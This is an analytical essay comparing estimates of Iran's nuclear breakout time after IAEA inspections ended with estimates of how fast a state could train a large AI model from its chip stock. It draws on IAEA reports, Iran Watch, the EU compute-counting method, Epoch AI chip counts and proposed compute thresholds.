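The IAEA lost its information in two stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places than the basic safeguards agreement. Inspectors could no longer monitor the workshops that make centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran removed the agency's JCPOA monitoring equipment, and the IAEA (2025) says it then lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges and their main parts, and about uranium ore concentrate. This means an unbroken record of where material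 or equipment has been since inspectors last checked it. The agency does not expect to recover that record, and without it inspectors cannot establish how much there should be by counting what Iran chooses to show them.

Before June 2025 this gap made little difference to breakout estimates, because inspectors were still counting about 18,000 working centrifuges in the declared plants. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10 percent more advanced centrifuges than it installed after February 2021, it would have 1,334 extra. By Iran Watch's output figures, those could do about 6,100 SWU a year. That would have added only about an eighth to the main plants' capacity, but if those plants are out of action, it could be all the capacity Iran has. Starting from 60 percent enriched uranium, it would be enough to make fuel for one weapon in a week and for five in about five weeks. Iran Watch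 chose 10 percent as an illustration, and nobody outside Iran knows the real figure.

The second stage began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and the IAEA stopped its inspections. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed in Iran.

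Negotiations did not bring inspectors back. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures for inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution asking for more information about Iran's uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes Iran's foreign minister as saying that the resolution had disrupted relations with the agency.

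The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in February 2026 commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February, and inspections stopped again. Satellite images then showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant.

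In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that would have left the fate of the uranium to a final agreement, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one option. Three weeks later President Trump declared the memorandum over. This account comes from the Persian text of the IAEA's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

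### What was known by late November 2026

The agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, how highly enriched it is, or where it is, so the often-quoted figure of 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium applies only to the day the first strikes began. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency believed "a bit more than 200 kg" remained at Isfahan and some at Natanz, but inspectors have not been able to check.

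Even less is known about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency had planned to inspect it the next day. Seventeen months later, the agency told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" and did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

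Diplomats and the Institute for Science and International Security place the plant in the Isfahan tunnels but disagree about the damage. The Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls the tunnels heavily damaged, whereas the Korea Times reports that they appear largely unscathed. The Institute also names Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, as a place where Iran could rebuild its programme, from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium.

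Between June and September 2026 Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes did not damage.

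In its November report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It was describing the limits of what inspectors can verify, and did not claim that a diversion had taken place. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026) notes that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap to move towards a bomb. Even Israel does not allege that Iran is currently enriching uranium, according to the Korea Times.

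The two sides disagree about what prevents inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November that there was no technical obstacle and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens further attacks. Its deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ends permanently, and suggested that their visits might help the United States assess how well its weapons worked. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

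### Estimates without inspectors

After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch said it was impossible to predict how long Iran would need to make fuel for a small arsenal, so it calculated a range of cases. Iran could theoretically make fuel for five weapons in less than a month once a secret plant was ready, if it can recover most of its uranium and some of its centrifuges, but it could need several years if it can recover little or nothing. Iran Watch wrote before the 2026 war, so the range does not reflect any further damage.

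The table gives its minimum times for five weapons. The columns are three possible sizes of secret plant, and the weights are the amounts of uranium needed.

| Feed | Work | 3,132 centrifuges | 1,566 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 kg at 60% | 560 SWU | 15 days | 29 days | 45 days |
| 2,136 kg at 5% | 5,990 SWU | 5 months | 10 months | 15.5 months |
| 22,425 kg of natural uranium | 19,460 SWU | 16 months | 33 months | 50.5 months |

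The longest time is about a hundred times the shortest. The uranium Iran can use accounts for a factor of about 35, and the number of centrifuges accounts for a factor of three. The formula, bomb size and output per centrifuge are the same in every cell.

The technical disputes of earlier years would change these figures much less. Using the Institute for Science and International Security's lower figures for output would lengthen every breakout time by about 17 percent. Using a full significant quantity instead of 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium would add 39 percent. Allowing for inefficient cascades might add another 70 percent, if the Institute's correction for 3.5 percent uranium also held for other feeds. Together these changes would nearly triple every breakout time. The 15 days would become about six weeks, but the longest time would still be about a hundred times as long.

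Recovering more than 167 kg of 60 percent uranium wouldn't shorten the time Iran needs to make five weapons, which is why Iran Watch found that halving the pre-strike stock left its times unchanged. Below 167 kg, the time rises quickly. If Iran could recover only 100 kg, it would have enough for three weapons and would have to make the other two from 5 percent uranium, so the largest plant would need about ten weeks instead of two. Grossi's figure is slightly more than 200 kg, so if he is right and Iran can reach the material, centrifuges are the main constraint.

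The size of the plant can also matter less than the table suggests, because the table's times don't include building the plant. If Iran installed two cascades a month and started each one as soon as it was ready, it would finish the fuel for five weapons with only six cascades installed, so the smallest plant in the table would finish as soon as the largest.

Some of the uranium may also be in the wrong form. Centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride, and the strikes heavily damaged Iran's declared plant for making it. Before Iran could enrich natural uranium it had not already converted, it would have to build another plant or use a secret one, which would add time and increase the risk of detection. The strikes also damaged the facilities Iran had used, or planned to use, to make uranium metal, and killed several senior scientists. Iran Watch thinks this has probably slowed weaponisation but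 does not say by how much.

The declared plants have no centrifuges known to be working, so the simple formula for their breakout time now divides the remaining work by zero. This result doesn't show that Iran is any particular number of months further from a bomb than it was in May 2025. Breakout time now depends on how many centrifuges Iran had in storage or could repair and on how much uranium it can reach, and perhaps only Iran knows these numbers.

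Inspectors could still reduce the uncertainty about Iran's uranium. If Iran let them into the tunnels at Isfahan, they could weigh the uranium there, although uranium buried or destroyed elsewhere would remain hard to account for. They have no such starting point for centrifuges, because nobody independent has counted the machines Iran made after February 2021.

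## Estimating training time from a chip stock

Iran's breakout time became very hard to estimate once inspectors stopped counting its centrifuges. No agency has ever counted the world's AI chips, so analysts infer the number from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. Breakout time is again the work divided by the rate, with one new term, the usable share:

**time = training compute ÷ (chips × usable share × peak speed per chip × utilisation)**

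The usable share is the fraction of a state's chips that it can use for one training run, and corresponds to the share of Iran's centrifuges that were running. Peak speed is the maker's rated speed for the chips, and utilisation is the average fraction of that speed they achieve over the run, including stoppages.

Doubling any of the four terms in the denominator halves the estimated training time. A factor-of-two error in any of them therefore shifts the estimate by a factor of two, so the inputs analysts know least well add the most uncertainty.

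### The European Commission's method

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so developers have to estimate that number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give them a hardware-based method:

**C = N · L · H · U**

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation. Solving for L gives the breakout formula without the usable share. The Commission doesn't need that term, because the developer knows which chips it used and N counts only those.

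In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train a language model with a billion parameters. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion floating-point operations per second and a utilisation of 50 percent, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If a developer uses several kinds of chip, the peak speed is their average, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the operations for each period separately and adds them.

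The European Commission also accepts estimates of C based on the model and its training data instead of the hardware. For many language models, C is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations on any chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests that agreement between the two methods could help verify what a developer declares.

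Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. An outsider estimating a foreign state's chips will usually be less accurate, because developers have access to their own records.

The Commission also counts computing used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not computing used for failed experiments or safety testing. A breakout time calculated this way covers one successful run by a state that already knows what to train. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the computing that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final run for a model built at Thomson Reuters cost less than $450,000 in chip time, while the whole project cost about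 $40 million. Much of the $40 million paid for research that the company can reuse, so a repeat would cost less, but a state attempting its first large model would have to pay for that kind of work too.

### How many chips

Most public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing, data and money that go into AI. It calculates the number of chips sold from chip makers' reported revenue and analysts' estimates of average prices, then estimates how many went to each buyer.

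Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how indirect that last step is. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one bought. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, which Epoch AI converts to about 21 percent of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' figures implied a share of 11 percent for Meta in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13 percent for 2025 because a constant share would have meant that a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending went to Nvidia, which it thought unlikely. It credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves, and Chinese customers with everything Huawei makes.

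The results are in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned 71 percent of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, or a little more than a million H100e.

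Chip ownership doesn't show how many chips each AI laboratory uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google divides its own among its AI laboratory, other products and cloud customers. Epoch AI's estimates for individual laboratories give a median and a 90 percent interval. The interval for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is narrow, from 551,000 to 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI can track the company's own data centres. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips.

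Analysts can also estimate a chip stock from its power supply. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's estimates for the same dates are 103,000 and 1.7 million H100e, so power per H100e fell from roughly 1.9 to 1.1 kilowatts as newer chips arrived. Converting a data centre's power supply into computing may therefore give an answer that is wrong by nearly a factor of two if the analyst assumes the wrong chip generation.

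Counts based on sales also exceed the number of working chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Nvidia and others record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installing the chips in a data centre can then take further weeks or months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a three-month delay means that delivered chips exceed working ones by about a third. Growth may be slowing, since Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

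### Which country has them

Epoch AI reports chip ownership by company, but a breakout estimate is for a state, and American companies often build data centres abroad. Location probably matters more than ownership here, because a government could seize foreign-owned chips on its own territory and could lose access to chips that its companies rent or own elsewhere.

Epoch AI has also estimated where chips went, using customs records and data on chip production. According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, Epoch AI's estimates show that the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent. China received 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip had at most about half the power of the average chip delivered elsewhere. Iran's stock of centrifuges was similarly uneven, with many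 old IR-1s that did little of the enrichment.

Estimates of China's total vary widely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. That is over four times Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025. Growth during 2026 could explain much of the difference. The Institute also counts smuggled chips, which Epoch AI leaves out, and about a million H100e that Chinese customers rent from foreign cloud companies. The rented chips should probably not count towards a breakout, because other governments could order those companies to cut off access.

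### Number formats and mixed chips

An AI chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. Computers can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an AI chip performs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. The Commission's example uses the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, while the chip's 8-bit peak is about 2,000 TFLOP/s. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of format, and the number of operations in a training run depends on the model and its data. A developer who can train in 8 bits therefore performs the same number of operations in about half the time.

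Epoch AI converts a stock of mixed chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. Chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic are counted at their 16-bit speed. Because that speed is still divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, such a chip counts for half of what it would contribute in a 16-bit run. This could understate the stock of a state with many older chips and overstate its breakout time.

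In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) use the same formula, solved for the number of chips, to estimate how many Brazil or Mexico would need for a run of 3 × 10^24 operations. They rate the H100 at its 8-bit speed of 2,000 TFLOP/s and its predecessor, the A100, at its 16-bit speed of 312 TFLOP/s. Mixing formats makes the H100 look 6.4 times as fast, but it is only 3.2 times as fast when both run in 16 bits. For a 90-day run, their formula gives about 350 H100s or 2,240 A100s. (Their text attaches the 350 to the 150-day run, for which the formula gives 210.) If the H100s also ran in 16 bits, the state would need about 700 of them.

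Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's index for such work includes memory and how fast chips exchange data as well as arithmetic speed, and the newest chips improved more in the first two. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 73 percent of this capacity in mid-2026 but only 50 percent of peak speed. When Epoch AI checked its index against a real model, a Blackwell system achieved about half the predicted output.

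The index measures inference, so it can't directly replace H100e in a training estimate. But training large models, like inference, depends on memory and on communication between chips, so a stock of newer chips probably trains faster than an estimate based on its H100e count. An AI chip's rating depends on the job, unlike a centrifuge's SWU rating, which is the same whatever uranium it is given.

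### The usable share

A state is unlikely to get every chip it holds into one training run, because many are running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between inference and R&D. If other owners are similar, a government could divert about half of the chips without interrupting services. To divert more, up to nearly all of them, it would have to accept disruption to those services.

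Chips in different cities need fast links to train one model together. All chips also need electricity. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so 100,000 H100s need around 140 megawatts. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that one of China's largest AI sites has up to 286 megawatts for its computing equipment, but about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. If that is among China's largest sites, most of the country's chips must be spread over many smaller ones.

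Software also makes it hard to use different chips from a stock in the same training run, because developers write training programs for particular chips. A run that combined Nvidia and Huawei chips would need a good deal of extra work. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) lists better software among the things Huawei must still develop before customers can use more of its hardware's rated computing power.

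All of these limits can change. A government planning a breakout can lay cables and adapt its software before it starts, so it could later use a larger share of its chips than it can today. Outsiders have little evidence for any particular value of this share, which makes it the least well-supported number in the formula.

### Utilisation

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips or repairs. In *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, written for the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, Smolaks (2025) says that training servers operate only 80 percent of the time on average. While they are operating, even well-optimised models reach just 35 to 45 percent of the chips' maximum speed. Multiplying the two figures gives an average of 28 to 36 percent of maximum speed over the whole run.

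An analyst can include the 80 percent in either the usable share or utilisation. Including it in both would count it twice, which is the mistake the Iranian study made with centrifuge losses.

Other estimates are higher. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, and Malagon and colleagues use 55.2 percent, which they take from a collection of earlier estimates. These percentages can't be compared directly because they may refer to different peak speeds. Multiplying each by its peak gives the speed an H100 would sustain.

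| Basis | Peak speed | Utilisation | Sustained speed per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolaks, with stoppages | 989 TFLOP/s | 28 to 36% | 277 to 356 TFLOP/s |
| European Commission | 989 TFLOP/s | 50% | 495 TFLOP/s |
| Malagon and colleagues | 2,000 TFLOP/s | 55.2% | 1,104 TFLOP/s |

Smolaks does not specify a number format, so the first row assumes 16 bits. The highest figure is four times the lowest, whereas estimates of the IR-1 centrifuge's output differed by a factor of two. Malagon and colleagues' value exceeds the H100's peak 16-bit speed. A training run could reach it only by doing most of its arithmetic in 8 bits with unusual efficiency, so it is better treated as an upper limit than as an expected speed.

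### A worked example

Suppose a state wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, which is about Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025. The state has 100,000 H100s, all usable, and trains in 16 bits. Their combined peak is 100,000 × 989 × 10^12 = 9.89 × 10^19 operations a second. At 35 percent utilisation they sustain 3.46 × 10^19, and the run takes 1.44 × 10^7 seconds, or 167 days. At 56 percent, which is close to Malagon and colleagues' percentage but measured against the lower 16-bit peak, it takes 104 days.

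The next table changes one input at a time from the 167-day case.

| Change to the base case | Training time |
|---|---|
| No change | 167 days |
| Utilisation of 28 percent | 209 days |
| Utilisation of 56 percent | 104 days |
| Half of the chips usable | 334 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic, still at 35 percent of peak | 83 days |
| Training compute 30 percent higher | 217 days |
| Training compute 30 percent lower | 117 days |
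| 36 percent fewer chips | 263 days |
| 61 percent more chips | 104 days |
| The stock grows 3.3-fold a year and new chips join at once | 133 days |

The two rows for the number of chips use the ends of Epoch AI's interval for Google DeepMind, relative to its median. Outsiders can expect about that accuracy when they can see a company's total spending but not how it divides its chips. Uncertainty about utilisation produces a range almost as wide. Using 8-bit arithmetic can by itself halve the training time, although few runs could use it throughout.

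The errors multiply, so training on the same 100,000 H100s takes 418 days if only half the chips are usable and run at 28 percent of their 16-bit peak, but 52 days if all are usable and run at 56 percent of their 8-bit peak. By comparison, the dispute over the IR-1's output changed the official estimate for Iran by only a few months.

In the last row of the table, new chips join the run as they arrive, like the reinstalled centrifuges in ISIS's estimates, which shortens training by about a month. An agreement that stopped chip production or imports would remove that reduction.

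Real stocks are much larger than 100,000 chips. The table below uses the same assumptions, 35 percent utilisation at 16-bit precision, with Epoch AI's median estimates of chip stocks at the five leading American laboratories at the end of 2025. It treats each H100e as an H100.

| Laboratory | Computing capacity | Whole stock | One tenth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 H100e | 10 days | 96 days |
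| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 H100e | 11 days | 106 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100e | 14 days | 140 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 H100e | 17 days | 168 days |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 H100e | 27 days | 272 days |

No laboratory would give every chip to one run, and the largest of these stocks are spread over several sites, so the column for the whole stock gives a lower limit on training time. Even a tenth of OpenAI's capacity could train such a model in about three months. Assuming a tenth of the stock rather than all of it changes the estimate far more than any dispute about the number of chips.

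Solving the formula for the number of chips gives the largest usable stock that would keep breakout time at a year or more, as American officials wanted for Iran in 2015. For a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, that limit is about 46,000 H100s at 35 percent utilisation, or 29,000 at 56 percent. SpaceXAI had the smallest capacity of the five, and it was more than 13 times the larger limit. A cap meant to leave a year's warning therefore can't rely on the size of the stock alone while companies keep their chips for inference. It would have to limit the usable share, for example by restricting the connections between chips. These limits assume a fixed training target, and they would fall if better algorithms reduced the operations needed.

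### One week or three

The formula can also be used to check a published figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Chips totaling 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations.

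| Speed of each H100 | Time for 10^22 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full 8-bit peak | 3.6 days | 12 months |
| Half of 8-bit peak | 7.2 days | 2.0 years |
| Full 16-bit peak | 7.3 days | 2.0 years |
| 56 percent of 16-bit peak | 13 days | 3.6 years |
| 35 percent of 16-bit peak | 21 days | 5.7 years |

The run would take a week if the H100s ran at their full 16-bit speed, which no training run sustains. At 35 percent utilisation it would take three weeks. But that full 16-bit speed is almost exactly half the 8-bit peak, and Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation in 8 bits when they estimate the cost of training existing models. Their one-week estimate may therefore already allow for imperfect utilisation, in which case it optimistically assumes that the run can use 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

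Assuming fast training is safer when setting a limit on unmonitored chips, because the limit should hold even against a skilled developer. If the developer turns out to be slower, the limit is merely stricter than necessary. The same assumption would mislead someone estimating how long an ordinary laboratory would take.

The difference between one week and three also matters less than the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds. Sixteen chips can cross the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations within a month at any of these speeds, so the rule can't prevent small unmonitored runs just above it. The same chips would need at least a year, and probably several, to complete a banned run of 10^24 operations.

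## A training target that moves, and work stored in existing models

The estimate that 100,000 H100s would need 167 days assumed a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly what one existing model took to train. Analysts of Iran had a much firmer target. They disagreed about whether a bomb needs 13 kg or 28 kg of weapon-grade uranium, but the physics of the chain reaction sets a minimum that doesn't change from year to year. The amount of training needed to produce a prohibited AI model is unknown, and it falls as methods improve.

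### No significant quantity for AI

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model, and give this as a reason for setting their proposed ban as low as 10^24 operations. Governments have chosen higher thresholds for other purposes. The table shows how long the same 100,000 H100s, at 35 percent utilisation, would take to reach each one.

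| Training compute | Where the number comes from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 8 hours |
| 10^25 | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | 3.3 days |
| 10^26 | American reporting rule, 2023 to 2025 | 33 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Estimate for Grok 4 | 167 days |

The longest time is 500 times the shortest. By comparison, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the harshest critic of the IAEA's significant quantity, would have reduced that quantity by a factor of about eight.

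The American and European thresholds decide which developers have to report or take extra precautions, and are not estimates of where danger begins. A breakout estimate requires choosing a dangerous ability and estimating the number of operations at which a model gains it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop a model that would, or be modified to do either. Including models that only help with research lowers the target by an unknown amount, because such models will probably arrive first.

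Some models that anyone can download already exceed the proposed ban's limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. If training methods had not improved, a state that exceeded the limit by a factor of four would gain little beyond what it could already download.

### Better methods shrink the run

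Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Researchers usually measure this by choosing a level of performance on standard tests, finding the models that reached it with successively less compute, and fitting a line through them. The best-known estimate, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024 using models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed falls about 3-fold a year. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a newer estimate of about 6-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that turn the model into a useful assistant. It gives 16-fold or about 60-fold, depending on how the results are averaged.

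The next table applies each rate to the 167-day run after one year. The last column gives the largest usable stock of H100s that would keep training time at a year or more.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Operations after one year | Time on 100,000 H100s | Stock giving a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | 167 days | 46,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 × 10^26 | 56 days | 15,000 |
| 6-fold | 8.3 × 10^25 | 28 days | 7,600 |
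| 16-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10 days | 2,900 |
| 60-fold | 8.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 days | 760 |

At the prices Scher and colleagues use, 760 H100s cost about $24 million. No comparable discovery could have helped Iran, because better centrifuges do the enrichment work faster but don't reduce the amount needed.

Each of these estimates is also very uncertain. An Epoch AI newsletter that collects them gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the first, and 2-fold to 50-fold across different families of models for the second. Its author's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. A year later, the 167-day run would take 84 days at the low end of that interval and just over three days at the high end.

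The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI estimates the rate of catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. A follower knows the goal is possible, may have learned how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. A state trying to go beyond every existing model has none of these advantages. The rate for such a state is harder to measure because an estimator would need to know how well older methods would have worked in much larger runs that nobody carried out. If the prohibited model resembles one that already exists, the catch-up rate is the right one to use.

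MIRI's method is fragile. In the full version of the post, the fitted rates range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level of capability. One reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result, but withdrew the point because removing them only lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The reader still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. But when the reader and MIRI compared forecasts for one recent DeepSeek model, both thought a fall of about 13-fold in a year was likely. The catch-up rate is therefore probably well above 3-fold, but the evidence for 60-fold is much weaker.

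If methods improve fast enough, a state can finish training sooner by starting later. If they improve 3-fold or 6-fold a year, the state would finish the 167-day run soonest by starting at once. At 60-fold a year, a state that could adopt each improvement as it appeared would finish soonest by waiting eight weeks, taking 145 days including the wait.

A fixed cap also becomes less effective as training requirements fall. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took four times as much computation as a run of 10^24 operations. A run of that size could match R1 about 15 months after its release if requirements fall 3-fold a year, or four months after if they fall 60-fold. By any of these estimates, a developer could already match R1 without breaking the proposed ban. Matching it with fewer than 10^22 operations, the level below which Scher and colleagues would require no monitoring, would take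 five and a half years at the 3-fold rate and a year and a half at the 60-fold rate. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips.

A cap on the size of training runs might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If good ideas help more in larger runs, some of the measured progress came from using old ideas at larger scale, as the compute used to train notable models grew about 4-fold a year. Freezing the size of runs would end that part of the progress. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations,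 and applying the conclusion to modern models requires extrapolating by another factor of 100,000. Epoch AI's newsletter attributes much of the progress to better training data, which developers may be able to keep improving under a cap.

### What developers do not disclose

An analyst could instead base the target on the best existing models, but their developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some of the notable models they compared. Outsiders therefore rely on indirect evidence, which sometimes gives surprising results.

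Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason step by step then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a larger model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments.

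Anyone who assumed that a better model requires a larger run would therefore have overestimated the time needed to match GPT-5. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs were growing 5-fold a year. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next flagship.

A run with fewer operations is not proportionally shorter if the remaining operations are slower. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pre-training but no more than 20 percent for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning models. If a third of the operations in the 167-day run were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, the run would take about 306 days.

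### The experiments before the run

The final training run is usually a small part of the computing a developer uses. Denain and Wu compare three companies. For OpenAI, they use earlier work by Epoch AI, which estimated the cost of the final runs behind OpenAI's released models and compared it with reports of total spending. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they take research and development spending from stock market filings and estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, assumed utilisation and the price of renting chips.

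The last column below shows how long the 167-day example would take if a state had to run experiments in the same proportion on the same chips.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Run plus experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 4.8 years |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 3.7 years |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 2.0 years |

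Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, and that experiments account for a smaller share of operations because they use chips less efficiently than final runs. Spending is the better measure for a breakout estimate, because rental cost depends on how long chips are occupied. The MiniMax figure is less secure, because a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of the company's final-run spending. Without its video models, the figure falls to around 12 percent.

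The times in the last column are too long for most breakouts, because the companies' research also covered models they never released and ideas for later ones. A state that follows others can also skip many of the experiments by learning which ideas work from publications, rumours and the behaviour of released models. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

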